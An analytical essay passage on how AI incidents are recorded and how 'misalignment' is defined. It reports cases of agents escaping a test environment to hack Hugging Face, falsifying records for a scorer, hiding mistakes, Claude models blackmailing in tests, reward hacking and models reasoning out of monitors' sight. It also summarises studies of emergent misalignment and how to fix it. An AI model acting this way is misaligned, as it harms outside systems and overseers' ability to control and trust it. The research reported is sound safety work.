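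Which of Hoffmann's mechanisms applies to Gemini depends on whose explanation is right. The pictures are an AI failure if the system did something Google did not want. They are integration harm if prompt rewriting worked as designed but Google applied it where it did not belong, and harm by design if Google meant to disadvantage white people. When the evidence is unclear, Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional, which is a sensible default but favours whichever company has disclosed the least.

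Hoffmann's six mechanisms do not include misalignment. The intrusion falls under AI failure, along with biased sentencing software and wrongful arrests based on faulty facial recognition. Misuse is a poor fit because it requires a user who intends harm. However, Hoffmann allows several mechanisms per incident, so someone classifying the intrusion can record both what the agents did and OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings.

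The OECD's records are inconsistent even about the intrusion. Its first record links the event to the principles of security and safety. Four days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) replaced safety with accountability and listed the harm under property and disruption, without mentioning critical infrastructure. Two articles about Gemini reported the same $90 billion fall in Google's market value. The classifying model labeled one an incident because it counted the loss as harm to property, but excluded the other because it treated financial loss as outside the definition.

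### Reporting rules and the fears behind them

Databases depend mostly on what becomes public, while reporting laws can require companies to disclose events that nobody else knows about. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers of the most powerful models and reflects the concerns of catastrophic-risk advocates. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
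- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

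Developers must normally report these incidents to the state within 15 days. The Hugging Face intrusion may not have qualified. It injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage on the scale the law requires, so it could qualify only under the deception clause. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether this involved deceiving OpenAI, since the known attempts to falsify records were aimed at an automated scorer. Lawyers could also dispute whether a hacking test is designed to bring out such behaviour.

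The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The clause on rights covers the kind of harm that concerns AI ethics researchers. Unlawful discrimination by a risk model like the Dutch one could qualify, even if the model worked as its developers planned. A teenager's suicide could also qualify if a chatbot contributed to it. The definition does not mention deception or loss of control, so an AI system's escape from a test would count only if it led to one of the listed harms.

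SB 53 applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Hoffmann argues that computing power is a poor guide to which systems cause harm, since many of the incidents she studied involved small, specialized systems. That is a good reason not to rely only on laws like SB 53, but it doesn't show that the law targets the wrong models. The law's supporters are worried about disasters that haven't happened yet and so can't appear in a database.

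In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the omission the next day and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

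OpenAI published its framework for reporting AI misalignment on 16 September. The framework defines misalignment as a divergence between AI systems' goals or actions and human intentions and values, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI published six cases from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. Agents had made up data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people in charge of them.

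A definition that includes human values could easily cover a racist answer, but the cases Wheatley describes all involve agents exceeding or concealing what they were supposed to do. The cases are useful because outsiders would probably never have heard of them otherwise. But OpenAI chose which six to publish, and readers can't tell how many it left out.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, giving themselves extra permissions, inventing results or covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed private information to the report.

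The word "deliberately" favours the misalignment interpretation. METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" were behind such behaviour and how training produced them. Nguyen and colleagues think this question distracts from a company's decisions. But METR also wants investigators to ask which safeguards were active, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review the work, both of which would help someone looking for negligence.

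METR's list probably overlaps very little with the AI Incident Database. Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker happened before deployment, while METR studied agents that companies were using internally.

### Why counts are not rates

The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and its entry numbers have more than doubled since then. Over that time more people used AI, journalists wrote more about it, and editors kept adding old events, so the increase doesn't mean that AI became twice as dangerous. In September 2026, for example, editors added an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, based on a 2022 news story.

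Press attention distorts the record. Hoffmann thinks the database has too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few cases of integration harm. Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent rich countries, famous companies and events covered in English, and to miss harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. For example, a welfare department could wrongly bill people for years before the press reported it.

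Duplicate records can inflate an incident count. The OECD monitor has at least seven records that appear to describe the Hugging Face intrusion, dated from 21 July to 27 August. One reason is that the monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, nine days after it ended. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) wrongly describes the break-in as a trial of a new feature for OpenAI's coding agent.

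The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because it can combine many harms in one entry. Its Gemini entry also covers the chatbot's answers about Indian politics, and another covers 53 instances of OpenAI agents posting users' images on outside websites.

Even a perfect count would not give a rate without a record of how much people used each system. Suppose one make of self-driving car has 30 fatal crashes and another has 5 (invented figures). If there are 3 million of the first on the road and 100,000 of the second, the rates are

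30 ÷ 3,000,000 = 10 per million cars

5 ÷ 100,000 = 50 per million cars

The make with fewer total crashes has five times as many per car. A fair comparison would also need the distance each make had driven with the system switched on.

Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, ran into several of these problems when searching the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor for fatal or nearly fatal incidents. The results fell into five groups:

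- **Robots.** There were more than 50 incidents, including well over 30 fatal accidents with self-driving vehicles and about 15 involving weapons or other military uses.
- **Essential services.** Systems meant to protect people failed or did harm, such as a gunfire detector linked to a police raid in which a teenager died.
- **Hazardous guidance.** People died after following directions from navigation apps.
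- **Algorithmic recommendations.** Most cases involved social media posts that had allegedly influenced people who died by accident or suicide.
- **Conversational agents.** Chatbots encouraged violence or self-harm. In two known cases, people suspected that a chatbot had driven someone to suicide.

The robot figure is less alarming than it looks because many of the industrial robots ran on ordinary programming, surgeons controlled the surgical ones, and it was often unclear whether a Tesla's Autopilot was on when the car crashed. The chatbot figure is out of date because Tuovinen searched before most of the current lawsuits over suicides were filed. Tuovinen calls the findings tentative, partly because only one person sorted the incidents. They are a reasonable guide to how AI has been linked to deaths, but not to which kind of system is most dangerous.

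### One scheme or several?

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues for a common scheme because databases differ so much in structure and detail that researchers struggle to combine their data across industries and regions. A shared identifier for each event would at least show that the OECD's seven records and the AI Incident Database's single entry describe the same intrusion. Hoffmann also wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. Companies would then have to give details of the systems involved, which might settle many cases like the 48 she could not classify.

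The best argument for having several schemes is that people use incident records for different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists preventing repeats, discovering new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. An insurer mainly needs to know about losses and how widely people use a system. A safety researcher may learn more from an escape that caused no losses. If everyone had to use one list of causes, whoever wrote the list would decide whether the Hugging Face intrusion counted as misalignment or negligence.

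The AI Incident Database offers a workable compromise by keeping one entry per event and letting outside groups add their own classifications. These are supposed to have a basis in research or substantial industry experience, clear definitions and little overlap with existing ones. Rival camps could share the basic facts of an event, such as the date, the system and the company that ran it, while recording different causes.

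Adding classifications can't correct for what the admission rules leave out, because researchers can only classify events already in the database. If databases kept rejected submissions public, with the reason for each rejection, critics could check whether the rules exclude one camp's evidence more often than another's.

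## How far the word "misalignment" has been stretched

A database that listed misalignment as a cause of incidents would need an agreed definition, and there isn't one. Some people use the word only for an AI that works against its makers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, also applies it to a chatbot that tells someone to walk to the car wash instead of driving.

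*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known narrow definition, which calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is "trying to do" what the operator wants. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to get what that person likes and is only wrong about what that is. Learning that the person prefers oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

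The meaning of "alignment" has been narrowed as well as stretched. Christiano wrote that his definition was "significantly narrower" than some others. He had previously used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI that shares human values, including working out what those values are. He narrowed the term because he thought many of the problems that only the broader definition covered were less urgent and would need different techniques. He had no strong view on what the narrower problem was called, as long as it had a name.

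Even he did not always distinguish the operator from everyone else. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, he said that an aligned AI tries to do what "you" want and a misaligned one does not try to do what "we" want, then gave the example of a system at cross purposes with humanity. The difference matters a great deal when the operator and other people want different things, for example when the operator is a censor.

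### How the word spread

By January 2022, the alignment problem included toxic and false answers. Jan Leike of OpenAI told Fortune (2022) that InstructGPT, a model trained on human-written answers and reviewers' preferences, had not completely solved the problem. It still sometimes ignored instructions or said toxic things, and it could give false information. Ignoring an instruction may well fit Christiano's definition, but giving false information may only be a mistake.

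Others stretched the word further. IBM's *What is AI alignment?* lists bias and discrimination first among the risks of misalignment, and Google's Jack Krawczyk described correcting Gemini's pictures as part of "the alignment process". *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for "misaligned behaviors" in users' reactions, a method that can pick up almost any failure that disappoints a user. The consultancy Forrester used the word to reassure people after reports that OpenAI models had refused to shut down and lied to testers. Its *Gone Rogue?* argued that the models had not gone rogue and that their apparent disobedience was "actually misalignment", a predictable result of flawed training. Someone worried about catastrophic AI risk would agree with that description and find it alarming.

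Official definitions of misalignment vary even within one document. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the glossary as a propensity to act "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms", where the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A box on causes instead describes a model that acquires goals conflicting with its developers' intentions. The report also calls a chatbot that threatened a user misaligned because it "produced outputs no one intended", which is equally true of a chatbot that gets a date wrong. However, it keeps severe loss of control separate from today's reliability problems.

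Developers also disagree with one another:

- **OpenAI.** Its definition in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* covers behaviour "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". But the company lists censorship and political bias under human misuse.
- **Google DeepMind.** *Risk Areas*, a page about the company's report on the safety of highly capable AI, limits misalignment to actions that the AI "knows the developer didn't intend". Harm that the AI causes without realizing it is a mistake, which is a separate category.
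- **Anthropic.** In one set of case studies, Anthropic separates "harmful compliance", where a model obeys a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", where it acts on its own motivation against instructions. But in a review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic also counted as an "alignment issue" the model's tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Google DeepMind might call some of that a mistake.

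### Sartori's ladder and Haslam's creep

Political scientists had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they began applying Western terms to dozens of new states. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, separated a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing needs to qualify. A term can cover more cases only if it requires fewer properties. "Civil service", for instance, implies a modern state, "administration" implies less, and "staff" suits almost any political arrangement. A scholar who switches from "civil service" to "staff" gives up detail but still makes a precise claim. Sartori used "conceptual stretching" to mean applying a term to more cases without making clear which properties it still requires.

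The definitions of misalignment form a rough ladder of the same kind:

1. The AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions.
2. The AI is trying to do something other than what its operator wants, whether or not it recognizes the conflict.
3. The AI's behaviour conflicts with what some named party wants, whatever the AI was trying to do.

Any of these definitions is reasonable if people say which one they mean. But it is a mistake to count cases under the third and draw conclusions about the first.

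Calling a system misaligned without saying with whom causes a different problem. Sartori warned that a concept without boundaries applies to every case, so researchers learn nothing from applying it. His example was a theory of politics based on "groups", whose supporters never said what would not count as a group. Almost any answer a chatbot gives about abortion or immigration, including a refusal, will conflict with some community's values. Every chatbot is therefore misaligned with somebody, and the word is uninformative unless the speaker names the party.

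The psychologist Nick Haslam described a related pattern in *Concept Creep* (2016). Concepts of harm tend to expand outward to new kinds of behaviour and downward to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates this with bullying. In the 1970s the word meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It spread outward to workplaces, shunning and online abuse, and downward to acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted an equal.

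People now also use "misalignment" for other kinds of problems, such as bias, and for less serious ones, such as bad travel advice. As with "bullying," the broader meaning no longer requires intention.

Haslam sees both benefits and harms in concept creep. Calling neglect a form of abuse helped people recognize it as a problem, but very broad concepts can trivialize severe harm. Impressions of creep can also be wrong. Haslam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no general loosening of the criteria for psychiatric diagnoses between 1980 and 2013, despite many complaints that psychiatrists were treating normal life as illness. So a systematic count of how AI researchers have used "misalignment" would be better evidence of creep than a handful of quotations.

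### Whose intentions do four behaviours violate?

The four invented examples below show how much depends on the party and on what the system was trying to do.

| | Developer's wishes | User's wishes | Public's wishes | Was the system pursuing something else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | Usually violated | Violated, unless the employer likes the result | Violated | Usually unclear |
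| A chatbot praises a bad business plan | Violated, though training rewarded it | Satisfied now, violated later | Mostly unaffected | Probably, if it sought approval |
| A chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre because a government requires it | Obeyed | Violated | Violated, unless people support the ban | No |
| A chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty | Violated | Violated | Violated | Usually not |

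Nobody wanted the wrong date, so it is the clearest misalignment of the four under the "outputs no one intended" test. It normally isn't misalignment under Christiano's definition, because the chatbot was trying to give the right date and so wasn't working against anyone's intentions. The exception is a chatbot that guesses because it was rewarded for answers that seem helpful, which CSIS notes can teach a model to respond confidently when it doesn't know. That chatbot partly resembles the flatterer.

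The hiring tool mainly harms applicants, who are neither its developers nor its users. If the employer and the developer are both happy with it, the tool isn't misaligned under a definition that mentions only those two. Anyone who studies discrimination therefore has good reason to include the public in theirs. Flattery is difficult because the user wants two incompatible things, praise and a business that survives.

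The censoring chatbot obeys its developer. *Beyond the prompt* (2025) credits LaCroix and Bengio with the point that an AI can match its creators' intent perfectly and still be misaligned with its users' welfare. Christiano's definition allows for this because it defines alignment relative to a particular operator, so the chatbot can be aligned with the developer and misaligned with the user. OpenAI's decision to list censorship under misuse also makes sense, since it puts the blame on the people who imposed the censorship.

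In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, and value alignment if it holds to general principles such as honesty, even in unfamiliar situations. The censoring chatbot has goal alignment. It clearly lacks value alignment if it denies that the massacre happened, and less clearly if it admits that it cannot discuss the subject.

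### Arguments for the broad and narrow senses

Defenders of the broad sense can argue that the failures it covers share an origin. As CSIS explains, developers train a model to imitate a vast amount of human writing, including its bias, deception and overconfidence, and then reward answers that seem helpful. Bias, flattery and false confidence can all result, so a company that corrects only the most alarming behaviour may leave the cause in place. Experiments have since tested whether one kind of failure leads to others. But the same training also teaches a model to translate Portuguese, so sharing that origin isn't enough to make a behaviour misalignment. The argument is especially weak for the censoring chatbot, because its training worked as intended.

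Another argument for counting bias as misalignment is that if "alignment" is the name of the important problem, people may take the exclusion of bias to mean that bias matters less. That is a reasonable worry, but present harms can get equal attention under their own names. Bristow and colleagues take biased decisions seriously, and they consider "misalignment" a euphemism for them. "Discrimination" is a clearer word, and laws prohibit discrimination.

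A better argument for the broad sense is that the narrow one can make obedience sound like a virtue. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model that helps a dictator find dissidents, as instructed, is not misaligned. The company would presumably call this misuse, but a reader told the model is "aligned" could easily take that as praise.

The main argument for the narrow sense is that, without it, any defect seems to confirm a theory about loss of control. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that current training methods will lead to AI that escapes human control (all these numbers are invented). Every chatbot makes factual errors whether or not the theory is right, so another error should leave the estimate at 20%. Now suppose an agent knowingly breaks its instructions, and that this has a 60% chance of happening if the theory is right and 30% if it is wrong. The estimate should rise to

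(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%

Someone who calls both events "misalignment" may mistake the factual error for evidence of the second kind. *Current cases of AI misalignment* (2023) shows how to avoid this. It argues from present failures to greater danger from more capable systems, but it starts from a definition close to Christiano's, so a critic can check whether each case meets it.

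Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, also qualifies the word, calling models misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, skip the harder parts of a task and claim to have finished. The post attributes this to training that rewards apparent success, not to coherent hostile goals, but argues that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. It also makes a forecast that critics can test without agreeing on a definition of misalignment: a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, though it expects similar problems to persist where work is very hard to check.

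Christiano acknowledged a serious weakness in the narrow sense when he called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system, and the training objective doesn't settle the question. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but most people don't spend their lives trying to maximize it. Applying the narrow sense requires evidence of what a system was pursuing, and often there isn't much.

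### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, object to looking for safety inside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to lure someone to a harmful website or attachment. The email may look like any other urgent message from work. A model asked to write it isn't shown the website, so the only way it could reliably avoid helping criminals is by refusing to write emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

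Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about misuse. They say it applies "less strongly" to many cases of bias, accidents and reward hacking, and they make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also see some use in aligning models.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its use, so blanket statements don't help. This is sensible, but it answers the slightly different, practical question of where to put a safeguard, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that some belong in the model.

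A stronger reply is that their phishing example depends on the model not knowing the whole scheme. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake website and collects the passwords has seen all of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew much of the relevant context, since some of them wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorized. The argument therefore gets weaker as agents take on longer tasks, although a criminal could still divide the work among several agents.

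The July intrusion also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since OpenAI's standard instructions and software later made the same model far safer. Bengio and colleagues can accommodate this well, because they say loss of control would require a capable system, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment is only the propensity, so a model can remain misaligned even when its instructions and software make harm less likely.

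### A usage that keeps the distinctions

Much of the confusion would disappear if people said whom a system is misaligned with and whether they mean its behaviour or its goals. Developers sometimes do distinguish behaviour from goals. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take "misaligned actions" to complete difficult tasks, but said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". A claim about goals should need more evidence than a claim about behaviour, such as the same behaviour recurring in different settings, attempts to conceal it, or written reasoning that recognizes the conflict.

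Under this usage, the wrong date is an error and the hiring tool is discriminatory. The flattering chatbot is misaligned with its users' longer-term interests, and the censoring one obeys its developer in ways that harm its users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted against OpenAI's instructions, and those that recognized this in writing meet even Google DeepMind's strict definition of misalignment. These labels do not reduce OpenAI's responsibility, though Nguyen and colleagues fear that the word "misalignment" will shield the company from blame.

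Some cases will remain hard to classify, including Claude's misreading of evidence that it was on the real internet. One test would be to give the model ambiguous evidence in two kinds of task, one where being on the real internet means it must stop and another where it means it may continue. If the model is just bad at telling whether it is on the real internet, it should make similar mistakes in both. If it usually reaches whichever conclusion lets it carry on, "misalignment" is the better word.

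## Whether the rival readings predict different things

Rival readings of an incident differ in more than wording if the people who hold them expect different things to happen next. Few members of the four camps have written down such predictions, so those in the table below are inferred from the camps' arguments. In the table, "misalignment" is the catastrophic-risk reading, "immature product" is the developers', "institutional failure" is the AI ethics researchers' and "moral panic" is the accelerationists'.

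| | Misalignment | Immature product | Institutional failure | Moral panic | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour return in new forms after a patch? | Yes | Less and less | Yes, while the incentives stay the same | No | Misalignment and institutional failure |
| Does it spread to unrelated tasks? | Yes | No | No clear prediction | No | Immature product and moral panic |
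| Does it grow with capability? | Yes | No | Only if people rely on the system more | No | Immature product and moral panic |
| Do ordinary controls stop it? | For now, but not in far more capable systems | Yes | Yes, if someone makes companies use them | Yes | All except misalignment |
| Do harms fall on particular groups? | No | Only by accident | Yes, on people with little power | No | Misalignment and moral panic |

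Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are neither developers nor accelerationists, make the best-developed case for relying on ordinary controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species.

The last column matters because evidence can't distinguish between two readings that both predicted it. For instance, ChatGPT went on flattering people after OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update. People who blame training on approval would have expected that, and so would people who blame OpenAI's commercial incentives. Comparing companies would separate these explanations better, since a fault that comes from training should also appear in models from careful companies.

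### Whether a narrow fault spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although nothing in the training examples resembled this. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

The best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

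*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as teaching material. Learning to write bad code therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. The model had apparently also learned something about the kind of assistant that hides a flaw from its user.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another AI model score each model's completions. One model completed that one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

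GPT-4o again became more misaligned, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. But only 2 of the 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and 3 more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both each had over 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected (correlation 0.67 across 13 models).

Other attempts had equally mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%, though still about ten times the rate before training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 training datasets, and their susceptibility spanned almost its entire scale. Two models also lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some of what looks like bad intent in such tests may be lost competence.

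A narrow fault can spread, though it often doesn't. The cases where it does count against the view that every fault has its own isolated cause. The link with size favours the misalignment reading, but only 13 models were tested and most were unaffected.

Schreiber and Goldstein then saved copies of each model during training and looked for the latest copy that was not measurably more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs where emergent misalignment appeared, that copy had learned 93% of the task on average, though only 75% in the worst case. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

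Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were less successful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they varied the training schedule and found no version that was clearly better aligned and fit the training data just as well. The two results are compatible if stopping early works by giving up a little of the training. Stopping early also requires a developer to know what to test for, which Schreiber and Goldstein did because Betley and colleagues had already described the problem.

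### What happens when a model learns to cheat

Few developers train a model on sabotaged code, but most reward models for passing tests, and some models learn to pass by cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned this kind of reward hacking became misaligned in broader ways, such as reasoning about harmful goals and trying to undermine safety research.

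MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the problem and the remedy in an open model, although they note that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

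These results fit the misalignment reading fairly well, because misbehaviour spread from one task to unrelated ones. They also fit the product reading, because a sentence in the instructions largely prevented the spread.

Jose and Stastny then tried a more ambitious repair. Before any cheating began, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, so a developer who only asked for its opinions would have thought the repair had worked. But once the model learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

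Both teams gave their models hints about how to cheat, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often ordinary training leads to it. OpenAI recorded a rise in serious unauthorised behaviour while training the research model behind the July 2026 intrusion. The conditions were more ordinary than in the experiments, but there was no comparison group.

### Whether capable models fail consistently

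Catastrophic-risk advocates mostly fear an AI that pursues the wrong goal steadily and well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail like that or more randomly. They ran each model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

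Suppose an agent should score 1 on a task. In four attempts it scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, an average of 0.8. Then

bias² = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

variance = (3 × 0.2² + 0.6²) ÷ 4 = 0.12

error-incoherence = 0.12 ÷ (0.04 + 0.12) = 75%

An agent that scored 0.6 every time would also have a total error of 0.16, but all of it would be bias. It would look more like an agent with the wrong goal, while the first agent looks more like one that sometimes blunders.

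Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain it.

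Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate toy problem, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to move towards it reliably.

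Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. This favours the product reading and also suits critics who describe incidents in the language of industrial safety. Such accidents may still be hard to prevent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't use this method to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

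This doesn't necessarily refute the misalignment reading, because every task used to measure bias had a clear right answer, which left little room for a badly chosen goal. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve, so they think research on reward hacking has become relatively more important.

Second, error-incoherence compares attempts with one another and ignores how well the model planned each one. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly 99 times in 100 and breaks into another company's computers once. If an attack counts as 1 and good behaviour as 0, then

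bias² = 0.01² = 0.0001

variance = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

and error-incoherence is 99%, even if the agent planned the one attack carefully for days. The company that it attacked would care about the planning. The models in the study also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

### Whether repairs carry over

Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests give the best evidence on what happens after a patch. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training:

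- **Good behaviour in similar scenarios.** About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- **Good behaviour with reasons.** When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.
- **Advice to other people.** In these examples a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. They worked about as well as a set of scenario examples 28 times the size.
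- **Documents and stories.** Texts about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model with this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the blackmail score would have thought Anthropic had solved the problem.

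The advice examples generalized better, and the model trained on them did best on an audit. The misalignment reading correctly predicts what happens after a narrow patch, while the results of the broader training support the product reading. Kutasov and colleagues also offer an ordinary explanation for the original blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model had little guidance when it used tools to act on its own, and it fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

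Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly disappointing results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training, so the details evidently matter, but nobody has shown which ones.

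Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports the most optimistic result. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to retrain models to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Claude improved the scores for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. Someone who regards AI as an immature product would hope for this result. But Claude was trying to improve scores on these same benchmarks, and the blackmail experiments show how little one can infer from such scores about behaviour elsewhere.

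None of this research tests the ethics researchers' explanation that faults return because companies keep the same incentives, since an experiment on a model does not vary those incentives.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

OpenAI's standard instructions and software made the models from the July intrusion much less likely to attack other systems, so ordinary controls clearly can greatly reduce this risk. But other developers' tests have gone wrong too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet.

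Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. As at OpenAI, better containment would probably have prevented the harm without fixing the alignment problems.

The misalignment reading also implies that controls will weaken as models improve. There is some evidence of this for one important control, reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is developing methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead, and if they work, the weakening will be temporary.

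*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and transform the world within a few years. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, two of the people who disagreed most publicly on this question, took part in a two-day workshop to work out what would settle it. The participants searched for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none.

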